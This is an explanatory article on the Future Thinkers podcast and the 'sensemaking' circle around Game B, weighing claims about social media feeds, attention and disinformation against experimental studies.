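# Euvie Ivanova and Future Thinkers on sensemaking, attention and technology's effect on minds

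## The podcast, its hosts and the meaning of "sensemaking"

Future Thinkers is a podcast about technology, society and consciousness that Euvie Ivanova and Mike Gilliland, a married couple, started at the end of 2013. Over the following years, the hosts and their guests argued that commercial media, constant demands on attention and deliberate disinformation weaken "sensemaking", their word for people's ability to understand the world. They also argued that a society that understands the world badly will handle powerful technologies badly, including artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this argument came from two guests, the futurist Daniel Schmachtenberger and the entrepreneur Jordan Greenhall, who later went by the name Jordan Hall.

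### From two people talking to a village

On the Future Thinkers website, the hosts describe the early podcast as a conversation "between just the two of us". They were digital nomads at the time, earning money online while they moved between countries, and they had a base in Bulgaria for some years. Much of the press coverage that Future Thinkers lists is about that life, including a Bulgarian television interview about foreign entrepreneurs in the city of Plovdiv. By 2018 they were appearing on panels at blockchain conferences in Singapore and Chicago, and at the Oslo Freedom Forum.

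In early episodes, Gilliland and Ivanova talked to the psychologist Jordan Peterson about archetypes, to Kirby Surprise about ayahuasca and shamanism, and twice to Schmachtenberger about "neurohacking", the attempt to improve brain function through methods such as meditation and supplements. The focus shifted in late 2017, when Schmachtenberger returned to discuss existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and how one might design a post-capitalist system. Greenhall then spoke about global collapse, the loss of sensemaking and the need for collective intelligence, and he came back in episode 48 to talk about sovereignty. The episodes relevant to the argument run from late 2017 into 2019. Future Thinkers' *Sovereignty vs. Identity*, episode 97, has no guest and came out on 5 June 2019.

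By then the hosts were also teaching courses on personal sovereignty, and the podcast had a members' community. In October 2020 they went on The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 018* (2020) to present a "Smart Village", a rural community that would also be a laboratory for farming, building and self-government. They had in mind a 107-acre property in the mountains of British Columbia. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 018*, Ivanova expects about a dozen residents at first and never more than fifty adults, and the couple hope to raise two million Canadian dollars, mostly to buy the land. Gilliland thought their experience running group video calls, in which people tried to make sense of world events together, would help them run a village.

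By the spring of 2021, Gilliland and Ivanova were telling *Future Thinkers* listeners about a different property, which covered 400 acres and had a campsite, a private lake and a golf course. They planned to pay for some of the work by selling NFTs, unique digital tokens recorded on a blockchain. According to Future Thinkers' *Smart Village*, they bought the land that summer and expected the project to take more than ten years. As of June 2026, Future Thinkers was renting out camping pitches there but had not yet announced any retreats. It was also looking for investors and lenders, partly to restructure debt.

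Gilliland and Ivanova (2021) released what appears to be the last episode of *Future Thinkers* on 27 May 2021, and in July 2026 the newest items on Future Thinkers' *First Ever NFT Launches to Fund Smart Village and Regenerative 'Living Lab'* page still dated from that year. Ivanova wrote about motherhood, shamanism and what she calls "collective sapience" in the newsletter *Earth Mother* between August 2022 and 18 July 2023. In October 2022 she also posted two recorded conversations, one with the Australian Aboriginal writer Tyson Yunkaporta and one with Jim Rutt and the philosopher Bonnitta Roy. There is no sign of a newer episode, or of newer writing by her, up to December 2026, though this is poor evidence that she has changed her mind. The last episode came out a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so anything the hosts and guests said about AI concerned a technology most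 listeners had not yet used.

### Two meanings of one word

In this circle, sensemaking means working out what is happening, and what one's actions are likely to cause, well enough to decide what to do. Both individuals and groups can do it.

The term has an older use in the study of organisations, where the American theorist Karl Weick introduced it in the 1970s. The blog Drossbucket quotes, via Wikipedia, a 2005 definition by Weick and two co-authors: "the ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". This differs from the newer use mainly in the words "retrospective" and "plausible". "Retrospective" means that people act first and work out afterwards what they were doing. "Plausible" means that a story has to be good enough to carry on with, but need not be accurate.

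Weick's best-known case is the 1949 Mann Gulch forest fire in Montana. A crew was walking in to fight the fire when high winds spread it to 3,000 acres within ten minutes and cut off their way out. Thirteen firefighters died. Weick interpreted the disaster as a collapse of sensemaking. In his account, what the men saw no longer fitted any story they had about what they were doing there, and they lost confidence in their ability to act. He called such a moment a "cosmology episode".

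Weick also thought that sensemaking could fail, but he described sudden failures within a crew or an organisation, while the people around Future Thinkers worried about a slow failure across whole societies. They also used the word as a term of praise, for a skill that people can train and that is judged by whether it leads to the truth. The two uses come closest in a passage Drossbucket quotes about electronic information, where Weick describes how flawed data and people's limited capacity to process it make each other worse. Drossbucket spent an hour looking for a link between Weick and Schmachtenberger and did not find one. That search is too short to settle the matter, but the circle may simply have adopted the word because it appealed to them.

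Emerge's *Future Thinkers* interview with Ivanova and Gilliland discussed why sense-making "is broken for so many people right now". In Weick's account, people have always settled for plausible stories. Calling the process broken "right now" is a claim that it has declined, which needs evidence that people used to judge better, or that they would judge better today in different surroundings.

### The rest of the vocabulary

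The circle calls those surroundings the information ecology, the environment of media, institutions and incentives from which people get their information. Within it, the attention economy consists of businesses that earn money by holding people's attention, usually to sell advertising. Schmachtenberger uses the term "hypernormal stimulus" for an exaggerated trigger, such as an airbrushed photograph, that holds attention more strongly than the thing it imitates.

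A multipolar trap is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself, given what it expects the others to do, and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose ten news sites compete for the same readers. If nine run alarming headlines, the tenth loses readers by staying calm, so it runs them too, even though all ten might have preferred that none did. Exponential technology is technology whose power to affect the world grows at an accelerating rate, and the most relevant example here is AI.

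The podcast uses "sovereignty" to mean a person's capacity to perceive, make sense and act for themselves. The hosts took this idea from Greenhall, whose framework consists of perception, sense making and agency, according to Future Thinkers' notes for episode 97. Sensemaking is therefore one component of sovereignty, and a person could be good at it and still fail to act. The counterpart for groups is collective intelligence, the ability to understand and decide better than their members could separately.

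### The circle and Game B

Most of the people who talked this way knew one another. *The Liminal Web: A Technological View*, a draft essay on the Second Renaissance forum, dates their rise to between 2015 and 2020 and puts five programmes at the centre: Future Thinkers, Emerge, The Jim Rutt Show, The Stoa and Rebel Wisdom. According to the essay, the Covid lockdowns also gave them a boost, because people went looking for company on video calls just as the software had become good enough.

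The scene had no agreed name. *The Liminal Web* (Lightfoot, 2021) proposed its own title as the name and offered a rough test of membership, by which you have joined once about thirty per cent of the intellectual media you consume comes from the scene. A year earlier, in *State of Sensemaking 2020*, Second Renaissance (2020) had settled on "sensemaking", "not entirely happily", and listed it with "sovereignty" among the scene's buzzwords. Insiders wrote that report, and its profiles largely reproduce what each group wrote about itself, so it is good evidence of who belonged but weaker evidence of what they achieved.

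The following table draws on its profiles and on the lists of guests and appearances on the Future Thinkers site.

| Person or programme | Background | Link with Future Thinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Schmachtenberger | Futurist | Repeated guest, first on neurohacking and then on existential risk |
| Jordan Greenhall (later Hall) | Entrepreneur, Neurohacker Collective | Repeated guest; source of the hosts' account of sovereignty |
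| Jamie Wheal | Writer on flow states | Guest, on finding sensemaking in chaos |
| Jim Rutt | Former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems | Guest twice, on Game B; interviewed Ivanova alone and both hosts together |
| Rebel Wisdom | Media company that the journalist David Fuller founded in 2018 | Interviewed both hosts |
| The Stoa | Series of interactive group video calls | Interviewed both hosts, on the village |
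| Emerge | Non-profit media platform and podcast, begun in 2018 | Interviewed both hosts, on sovereignty |

The other programmes also shared guests. Schmachtenberger's *The War on Sensemaking*, the talk through which Drossbucket first connected the word with this scene, appeared on Rebel Wisdom. A listener who heard the same claim on four of these programmes might take it for four independent opinions, when it could easily be one opinion repeated.

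Game B was the closest the circle had to a shared political project. It is a loose movement that wants to replace the present competitive social order, which its members call Game A, with a cooperative one. Second Renaissance dates it to 2014 and names all four individuals in the table, Rutt, Hall, Schmachtenberger and Wheal, among its people. Roughly, the multipolar trap connects Game B to sensemaking. If competition pushes media companies to exploit attention, teaching individuals to resist doesn't remove the cause, and changing the rules they compete under starts to look necessary.

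On Game B, at least, Ivanova and Gilliland shared their guests' cause. Their site describes the podcast's subject as the evolution of technology, society and consciousness "towards a Game B society". In the 2020 interview, Rutt compared their village to a "ProtoB", a small community that tries to live by Game B principles now. He also said they had joined an incubator for such projects that he was helping with.

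One outsider to the scene, a blogger on systems thinking who reposted Lightfoot's essay, liked the piece but found much on its list of people and groups facile, insincere or dangerous. The blogger also wondered whether jealousy of their success had influenced this judgment, which is hard to check because the post gave no examples. Some of the scene's members eventually held a "death ritual" for the Liminal Web, partly because they were uneasy about belonging to anything so definable. They hoped it would somehow carry on afterwards.

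### Whose view is it?

Most of the record is long interviews in which the guest does most of the talking. A striking sentence from Future Thinkers is therefore quite likely to be Schmachtenberger's or Greenhall's, and one cannot attribute it to Ivanova merely because she was in the conversation. Her views and Gilliland's show most clearly in the episodes they recorded without a guest, and also in what they ask, take up and repeat in interviews. There are a fair number of episodes without a guest, and Future Thinkers lists five among episodes 86 to 97: one on "memetic war" and collective intelligence, one on adulthood and the skills the future will demand, one on taking apart one's identity, one on Jung's idea of the shadow (the part of the mind a person would rather not acknowledge), and the one on sovereignty and identity.

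Even these are not purely the hosts' own thinking, since episode 97 is built on Greenhall's framework. But the hosts use that framework for most of an hour with no guest present and teach a course alongside it, so they have endorsed it in the ordinary sense. Interviewing a guest is much weaker evidence of agreement, and the hosts may not share everything their guests believe. In the same dozen episodes, the biologist Rupert Sheldrake presents morphic resonance, his theory that nature has a kind of memory, which most biologists reject, and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff argues for human beings against transhumanism, the project of using technology to surpass human limits.

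The transcripts also need care. People talking for an hour round off numbers, exaggerate and leave out their sources, and transcription adds more errors. Rutt's producers warn that neither they nor the guests have revised their transcripts. A factual claim from an interview, such as one about what notifications do to concentration, is best treated as a report of what the speaker believed and checked against other evidence.

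## How feeds, notifications and disinformation are said to damage judgement, and what experiments show

Schmachtenberger used Facebook as his main example of a company that damages people's judgement without intending to. He discussed it on Future Thinkers in 2018, soon after Russian interference and the Cambridge Analytica data scandal had drawn attention to the platform, but his argument began with advertising and did not depend on either controversy.

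Facebook sells advertising, so it earns more when more people spend longer on the site. It uses AI and split testing to find whatever keeps each person there. In split testing, a company shows different versions of something to different users and keeps the version that works better. One user may stay for photographs of friends enjoying themselves without her, which make her feel left out but also make her click, and another for hypernormal stimuli such as airbrushed pictures of women. Schmachtenberger also counted polarising news as a hypernormal stimulus, because humans evolved in an environment where a nearby fight was worth noticing. He pointed to the titles of popular YouTube debates, in which one speaker "eviscerates" or, as Gilliland added, "destroys" another.

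Schmachtenberger blamed Facebook for "increased radicalization in all directions", echo chambers, worse sensemaking, teenage depression and suicide, and a greater chance of civil and world wars. In this account, nobody at Facebook has to want these results. He compared them to the harm an oil company does while making money. He also thought more sovereign users would be worse customers, because they would notice that their lives improved when they logged off and saw people in person.

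Facebook does sell advertising and test what holds attention, but the argument's other claims each need their own evidence: that hostile material holds attention best, that seeing it makes people more hostile, and that hostile people understand the world less well. Schmachtenberger's only evidence on eating disorders and suicide was that they had risen over the same period.

### Interruptions and calm technology

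Amber Case, who was then researching people's interactions with technology at MIT and Harvard, worried more about how often technology interrupts people than about what it shows them. In her 2017 interview with Future Thinkers, she described opening Gmail to do one task, answering the new messages at the top of the inbox instead, and never getting to the task. Desktop computers used to confine such interruptions to one place and one part of the day, but people now carry phones everywhere and the phones are on by default, so others come to expect an answer at any hour. Case once woke from three hours of sleep to seven calls from a friend who feared they were no longer friends.

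She thought people also lost the empty time they might have used to reflect on what they had read. After a long session on Reddit she remembered little of it, and she called such reading "Internet junk food". She also thought arguments had got worse. On an old web forum, an argument might involve fifteen people and a moderator who knew them, whereas on Facebook or Twitter tired and hungry strangers could join in from anywhere.

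Case's answer was calm technology, the subject of her book. She took the idea from two researchers at Xerox PARC, a computing laboratory, who had foreseen that technology would become abundant and attention scarce. A calm device gives people the same information with fewer alerts. She advised listeners to hide the inbox until they needed it, keep the phone on airplane mode, and write on paper what they planned to use the computer for before turning it on.

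Ivanova agreed with much of this. She said people were in a "pubescent phase" with technology and lacked self-control in using it, and she compared what they post online to "unfiltered monkey mind". She wondered whether the cure should come from better devices, from meditation and time in nature, or from both.

Case, like Schmachtenberger, blamed advertising, which she said made fake news profitable, and Ivanova agreed. But *Future Thinkers* took money from listeners through Patreon, and Ivanova said some had stopped giving after an interview with Jordan Peterson. "We're lucky to kind of benefit from controversy," Gilliland said. If a show that depends on donations can also gain from controversy, removing advertising would not remove the whole incentive.

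### Why rivals hide and falsify information

In another 2017 interview on Future Thinkers, Schmachtenberger suggested that "the real existential risk is a loss of sense making", because people cannot decide which dangers deserve attention if they cannot tell how fast the oceans are acidifying or what North Korea's missiles can reach. He blamed competition, which rewards people for keeping useful information from rivals and for misleading them, as a footballer does when he feints left and runs right. Companies and states have always acted on this incentive, but new media let them do so on a far larger scale.

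Ivanova told him she liked the point about sensemaking, and asked what could be done about "institutionalized ignorance". She had in mind schools that are outdated or serve purposes other than informing people, research that serves corporate needs, and propaganda in political media. This is about as clear an endorsement as she gives in the guest interviews, but she also widened the claim, because a school with an old curriculum may be slow to change without hiding anything from a competitor.

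Schmachtenberger replied that science was broken too. He said about half the articles in leading medical journals turn out within five years to be wrong or misinterpreted, so a reader might as well consult tea leaves. He gave no source, and neither host asked for one. Even if the figure is right, the conclusion doesn't follow. If five of a hundred drugs tested work, a journal whose reports of success are right half the time is ten times as good a guide as picking a drug at random.

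He repeated the figure in August 2019 in Rebel Wisdom's *War on Sensemaking*, where he explained the theory more fully and distinguished three qualities of information. Information is truthful if it matches what the speaker believes, true if it matches what others can verify, and representative if it gives a fair picture of the whole subject. An honest person who has reasoned badly is truthful but wrong. Accurate information can still mislead if someone has a reason to collect only some of the facts. Schmachtenberger's example was medicine, where companies can patent a synthetic molecule but not a natural one, and so pay for many more trials of synthetic drugs. Even if every trial were honest and correct, doctors would still know far more about synthetic treatments than natural ones.

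This last distinction is probably the most useful part of the talk, since it explains how a society could be misinformed without many liars. Schmachtenberger also thought there were many liars, and described intelligence agencies that mislead one another over budgets and agents within them who do the same over promotions. He compared even small falsehoods, such as a kind endorsement of a friend's bad book, to litter thrown from a car.

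Competition also encourages people to disclose discoveries and expose false claims, which Schmachtenberger gave little weight. Scientists win credit by publishing first, and they have good reason to expose a rival's false claim. His cancer researcher, who hides a breakthrough so that his funder can profit from it, will eventually have to describe the invention in public if the funder wants a patent. Schmachtenberger conceded that communist and fascist states produced disinformation too, and that the world would be hard to understand even if nobody lied, because no one can run a hundred-year trial of a drug before selling it. Both points weaken the case against capitalism in particular.

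### Do feeds make people more hostile?

Studies of other platforms have since given some support to Schmachtenberger's account of Facebook. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking, which favoured posts likely to attract clicks, likes and shares, with a feed that put the newest posts first. Twitter's ranking showed people more posts that were emotionally charged and hostile to the other side, and users said those posts made them feel worse.

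Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested how such posts affect people in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 American users of X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, appeared in *Science* the following year as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to check each political post in their feed for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence. Posts that showed at least four were flagged. After three days of normal use, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others for a week. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

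On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw fewer flagged posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, and those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with three years or more of rising partisan animosity in the United States, which makes a difference of about two points sound dramatic. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group. A 91 per cent cut in exposure had about as large an effect as a 23 per cent increase. Perhaps the extra posts, which came from other participants' feeds, were unusually provocative, but the similarity may be due to chance.

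The experiment also offers evidence on whether hostile posts increase engagement. In the 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in time spent on X, likes or reposts, and flagged posts attracted no more engagement than milder political ones. The Decoder's report on the published study described slightly less time on the platform and fewer likes among people with less hostile feeds. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that alternative rankings tested for six months achieved what its title describes. So an advertising business may be able to afford a calmer feed, which one would not expect from Schmachtenberger's argument. He could reply that a company competing for attention won't give up even a small amount of it.

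Piccardi and colleagues built their own rankings, so their results don't show the effect of a platform's ordinary algorithm. Academics working with Meta had tried to measure that effect during the 2020 US election by switching some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds, in experiments published in 2023. The users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or political attitudes, which appears to count against Schmachtenberger's theory.

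Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a possible explanation by moving people both onto and off the algorithmic feed. For seven weeks in the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X to use either its algorithmic or its chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 people finished the study. Moving people off the algorithm changed none of the political attitudes they measured, much as at Meta. Moving people onto it made them more conservative about current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index (one standard deviation is roughly a typical participant's distance from the average). Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr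 Zelensky.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect ran one way because people on the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them afterwards, so a user who switches the algorithm off still sees much of what it introduced. They acknowledge that people who started on the chronological feed may also react differently to new material. Only 24 per cent of participants started on that feed, most of them presumably by choice.

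Neither switch changed how much participants disliked the other party. X's algorithm seems to have moved opinion in one direction, mainly among Republicans and independents, rather than causing radicalisation "in all directions". The two experiments on X are still compatible, because a chronological feed contains angry posts from the accounts a person follows, so switching to it removes far less hostility than Piccardi's extension did. Leaving a platform altogether removes more, and Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised.

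### Attention without mobile internet

The best recent test of Case's complaint is a trial by Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), reported in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*. They recruited 467 American and Canadian iPhone users who agreed to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a laptop. Half began at once, while the others served as a control group for two weeks and then blocked it too. In the first group, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161.

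Castelo and colleagues measured attention with a five-minute task in which people press a key when they see a city and don't press it when they see a mountain. The first group's accuracy score rose from 2.75 to 2.91. The control group's score hardly changed until it blocked the internet too, and then it improved. The researchers divided the average change in attention by how much the changes varied between people, which gave an improvement of 0.23. They compare this to being ten years younger.

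The effect is real but modest. About 59 per cent of the first group improved, against 46 per cent of people who had changed nothing. Participants' own reports of attention lapses improved about three times as much as their test scores, so anyone who relies on how focused people feel, as podcast hosts and guests mostly have to, may overestimate the benefit. Only 119 of the 467 participants kept the block running for at least ten days, even though most had said beforehand that they were keen to use their phones less.

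Texts and calls still came through during the trial, so it is better evidence about constant internet access than about notifications. Castelo and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which the sound of a notification made people worse at demanding tasks, and a field experiment in which people who received notifications in batches said they could concentrate better. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* mentions an experiment in which 2.8-second interruptions increased errors. So Case was probably right about interruptions, and batching is close to what she meant by calm technology. Evidence that a silent phone on the desk also distracts its owner is less consistent.

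### Mood

Blocking mobile internet improved mood more than attention. On the measure Castelo and colleagues used, wellbeing improved by 0.45 and mental health by 0.56. When they texted participants to ask how they felt on a scale of one to ten, the group whose mobile internet was blocked averaged 6.6 and the control group 6.0. Participants knew the study was about phones and wellbeing, so their expectations may explain some of the improvement.

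Part of the benefit came from participants using the time to exercise, see friends in person, go outdoors and sleep a little more. This differs from Schmachtenberger's explanation, in which the content itself does the harm. But participants who began the trial with the most fear of missing out gained the most, which does fit his example of the user who sees her friends having fun without her.

Smaller changes have had mixed results. Castelo and colleagues say that blocking Facebook alone improves wellbeing only a fifth as much as their own intervention did. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which people who cut their phone use by an hour a day for a week were doing better four months later than people who gave up their phones completely for the week. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect of either X feed on wellbeing. The flagged posts in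 Piccardi's experiment raised anger and sadness by four or five points out of a hundred while people were browsing, but the difference had gone by the final survey. The amount of time adults spend on their phones seems to affect their general mood more than how companies rank posts.

Schmachtenberger's most serious claims, however, were about teenagers. The average age of participants was 32 in the phone trial and about 50 in Gauthier's study, and none of these experiments measured eating disorders or suicide.

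### Accuracy of belief, and what the experiments miss

The podcast's central claim is that people understand the world less well than they could, and the experiments provide the least evidence for or against it. Castelo, Piccardi, Gauthier and their colleagues did not report whether participants' beliefs became more accurate. Telling cities from mountains takes concentration, but a person can also concentrate on a false story. Someone who comes to feel less warmly towards the other party, or towards Zelensky, has changed an attitude, which could result from good or bad reasoning.

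Gauthier and colleagues came closest to addressing the question when they compared the contents of the two feeds. X's algorithm showed people 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists. The researchers did not test whether this left users worse informed, though most people would expect it to. Schmachtenberger would have some trouble calling the drop in news posts a loss, since he opened *The War on Sensemaking* by describing most news as propaganda.

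The experiments could also understate the harm. They change the feeds of a few thousand people but nobody else's, so participants still live among friends, journalists and politicians who have adapted to the usual rankings. If newspapers write angrier headlines because angry headlines spread, both the treatment and control groups read them, and comparing the groups would not reveal this effect. A seven-week trial also cannot show whether judgement has declined over decades, let alone whether feeds make war more likely.

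Schmachtenberger's theory of disinformation is even harder to test by experiment, because nobody can randomly assign companies or governments to compete or cooperate. Researchers could instead compare industries or countries with stronger and weaker competition, and count the falsehoods in each. In the interviews he gave a series of examples, many of them plausible, but they don't show whether competitive societies deceive themselves more than the communist and fascist ones he mentioned.

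## Personal sovereignty and collective intelligence as remedies

The hosts thought people should begin with their own minds. They explained what this meant in September 2018 in *Self Sovereignty with Mike Gilliland and Euvie Ivanova*, an episode without a guest. Gilliland defined sovereignty as the capacity to be "the exclusive controller" of one's mind and life, while knowing about options that family, school and employers don't usually mention. Ivanova added the capacity to make sense of what is happening and choose accordingly. Her addition matters because a person can be in full control of his life and still misunderstand the world around him.

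Both hosts traced their interest partly to school. Gilliland attended about half the time, and the adults around him recommended a career drilling for oil, so he taught himself from books and YouTube instead. Ivanova did well, but she came to see this as a disadvantage because she kept trusting the system and wasted time and money on university. She said that people who want to do something extraordinary will find no map and have to make their own.

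Ivanova did not think personal sovereignty made life easier. In her view, people with more freedom have to take more responsibility, and someone whose venture fails should ask what they did to cause it before blaming the crypto markets or their family. She acknowledged that outside forces sometimes leave a person with no good option. She also thought part of sovereignty was noticing when one had lost it.

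In episode 97, the hosts used Greenhall's division of sovereignty into perception, sensemaking and agency, which helps identify what has gone wrong. Suppose a woman keeps losing money on a cryptocurrency. She may never have looked at her losses, which is a failure of perception. She may have looked but feel certain the price will recover, which is a failure of sensemaking. Or she may know she should sell and still not do it, which is a failure of agency that more information won't fix.

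The hosts also discussed how labels and identities can restrict a person. "There is a huge freedom in not having an identity," Ivanova said, according to Future Thinkers. This is plausible at least in politics, where someone who identifies as a conservative or an environmentalist may resist a fact that embarrasses their side.

### The exercises

Ivanova borrowed an exercise from Robert Anton Wilson's book *Prometheus Rising* in which a liberal gives up all liberal media for a month and reads only the most conservative media she can find. Ivanova extended this to other habits of mind, so that a strict materialist would spend a month on mysticism, and a free spirit who hates paperwork would spend one on "extreme structure". She hoped people would eventually see that "taking sides is just stupid". Gilliland thought they were more likely to learn how to beat their enemies.

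They might also change sides. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched to X's algorithmic feed became more conservative, and a month of one-sided reading could have a similar effect. Reading two opposed accounts of the same event would probably be safer, because the reader could see what each left out.

Ivanova recommended biographies to people who couldn't imagine living differently, since biographies show how often remarkable people failed before they succeeded. However, few biographies are written about people who failed and never succeeded. The hosts also recommended meditation, plant medicines, and time in nature without media, sugar or alcohol. Ivanova had meditated for one to three hours a day for over a year. Gilliland pointed out that most people couldn't do that, and that a 40- or 50-hour working week leaves little time to think for oneself. The remedy may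 therefore be hardest to use for people with the most demands on their attention.

The phone trial by Castelo and colleagues gives some support to the break from media, since two weeks without mobile internet improved attention a little and mood rather more. Ivanova's evidence for meditation was weaker. She said, without naming a study, that studies measure how well the parts of a person's brain work in sync, and that most people are at 30 per cent while some experienced meditators reach 95. Researchers measure synchrony between particular brain regions at particular frequencies, but they have no general scale on which most people could score 30 per cent.

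### What makes one map better than another?

Ivanova thought people could replace their beliefs because they had constructed them. The brain receives sensory data, fills in the gaps and produces a seamless picture of the world, which she called "a beautiful construct". Beliefs are maps that people lay over this picture, and a different map may suit their purposes better. She invited listeners to take any belief and ask how they could verify it, then how they could verify that answer, and so on. She thought they would never reach a final proof this way, and that the only thing people could prove from first-hand experience was "I exist".

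René Descartes wrote almost the same sentence in 1641, and spent much of the rest of his *Meditations* trying to show that the outside world exists. Ivanova needs to show this too. If a person can verify nothing except her own existence, she cannot verify that she has the brain and sensory organs that Ivanova cites as reasons for calling perception a construct. She would also have no grounds for preferring a measurement of ocean acidity to a conspiracy theory, which would be a problem for a podcast about people losing track of the truth.

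The argument wrongly treats certainty as the only support a belief can have. A street map is a human construction, and nobody can prove beyond all doubt that it is right, but if it shows the station in the right place, people can use it to get there.

Ivanova suggested two tests for a map. The first was whether it is "more beneficial to what you're trying to accomplish". A false belief can pass this test, since a fund manager who wrongly believes he is a genius may attract more clients. Her second, better test was to work something out in words or in Photoshop and then see whether it succeeds in the physical world, as an architect does with plans. By this standard, a good map lets people predict what happens.

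In an earlier interview with Future Thinkers, Greenhall had described how this kind of testing builds skill. Someone learning to juggle doesn't know at first what the right movement feels like, but she can sense which attempts come closer, an ability he called discernment. She gradually combines the throws and catches into one motion, which he called coherence, and then practises until it takes little effort. Greenhall thought people learn physics and parenting through the same cycle.

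A juggler, however, knows within a second that she has made a mistake. An entrepreneur like Gilliland may find out within months, when nobody buys his product. People who misjudge ocean acidification or North Korea's missiles, Schmachtenberger's examples, may never discover their mistake through their own experience. They have to rely on what others have measured, so they need ways to decide whom to trust. The exercises seem better suited to choosing a career than to judging a missile programme.

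### Thinking in groups

The hosts turned to groups in Future Thinkers' *Meme Wars And Collective Intelligence* (2019), which they recorded after speaking at an event on governance in Berlin. They discussed "meme tribes", internet groups whose members share a set of ideas and slogans, and treated them as a way of meeting the need to belong. They also discussed how ideological frameworks, in Future Thinkers' words, "corrupt personal sovereignty on every level". If people join a tribe mainly for company, correcting its factual claims won't persuade many of them to leave, so it is useful that the episode also covers how to talk with someone who has different values.

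The hosts distinguished decentralised from distributed governance. As the terms are usually used, a decentralised system has several centres, as when provinces run their own schools, and a distributed system has none, so its members settle matters among themselves. The hosts wanted an "omni-thrive" system, in which every part of society does well. They also discussed dominance, tyranny and "natural hierarchy", so they did not assume that removing the centre would remove power.

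In episode 100, Jamie Wheal gave Future Thinkers three reasons why people struggle to understand the world and act on what they understand: its complexity, their cognitive biases and their limited ability to "digest grief". Groups can help with complexity by dividing the work. Nobody can master epidemiology, economics and law, but a committee can include someone who knows each. Bias is harder for groups to correct, because a mixed group may catch its members' errors but a like-minded one repeats them. Grief may lead someone who understands a report on climate change to put it away because he cannot bear it, and friends might help him when another report won't.

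Ivanova advised people to "find the others", a phrase she took from Timothy Leary, the psychologist who promoted psychedelic drugs. She meant people who were also investigating the nature of reality and living unconventionally. They might have useful knowledge, she said, and being among them "helps erase self-doubt". But self-doubt is sometimes correct, and a group that wants to see clearly has to be able to increase it. People who have all left conventional careers and beliefs could easily form a meme tribe of their own if they reassure one another. The hosts may not have seen this as a problem, since Future Thinkers listed "building meme tribes of the future" among the topics of episode 67.

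### Would human nature defeat a redesign?

Ivanova herself raised one of the better objections to the project in the 2017 interview on existential risk. She told Schmachtenberger that living things are essentially replicators, with tendencies that "may be very difficult to hack". People might fall back on those tendencies under any system, and she suspected that communism had failed partly for this reason.

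Schmachtenberger replied that communism was badly designed and had gone against good parts of human nature by taking away people's freedom. He said most of what people call human nature is conditioning. Humans are born unfinished and adapt to whatever surroundings they find, which is why a child takes a year to walk and a foal takes minutes. Armed groups have turned children into killers in Sudan, while Buddhist cultures have taught millions of people not to harm insects. He said even the drive to have children weakens as people become richer and better educated, and cited shrinking populations in Japan and Denmark, although Denmark's was growing. He accepted that people have an innate drive to develop themselves, but thought it became competitive only where one person's gain was another's loss.

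Gilliland called this "so well said", and Ivanova compared people to "the tentacles of the universe". The examples show that upbringing and circumstances change behaviour a great deal, but not that a society can choose to be cooperative and stay that way. If people are so easy to condition, someone can also condition the next generation to compete. Earlier in the interview, Schmachtenberger told Future Thinkers that militaristic cultures wiped out most of the peaceful ones. By his own account, then, a cooperative society would need some protection against the few who kept competing, however well it raised everyone else.

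Ivanova returned to the difficulty near the end, saying that the people who create economic systems are "not very enlightened at the moment" and that time was running out. Schmachtenberger answered that powerful people would change course once they understood that they too would lose under the present system, and he said he had seen many begin to. Neither host pressed him on the problem that, in a multipolar trap, everyone can understand that the outcome will be bad and still have no safe way to be the first to stop.

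### Training people or changing incentives

For episode 67, Future Thinkers recommended self-sovereignty "instead of offloading responsibility to external entities". This fits badly with the guests' view that the trouble comes from competition and the attention economy. People can sensibly protect their own minds, but doing so leaves those causes in place and other people exposed to them.

If enough people learned to protect their attention, the businesses competing for it might have to change, and Schmachtenberger thought sovereign users would be worse customers. But it seems a lot to expect of so many people, when most volunteers in the phone trial didn't keep their mobile internet blocked for even ten days. Schmachtenberger also wanted a new economic system, as well as a change in how people see themselves. Training might lead people to press for such a system, but that would be a political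 effect, and the hosts' exercises are mostly private.

It is also unclear whether the training works. Future Thinkers' *A Course In Personal Evolution Part 1* consists of ten video lessons with compulsory written exercises, and takes three to five hours a week for about ten weeks. The hosts promise clearer direction and better decisions. They support this with testimonials, such as one from Daniel Suett, who had felt "extremely lost" and says the course helped him document where he was in life and where he was going. That help may well be worth paying for, but his testimonial doesn't show that he judges things more accurately. The gap between self-reports and test scores in the phone trial suggests that people are poor judges of this sort of improvement in themselves.

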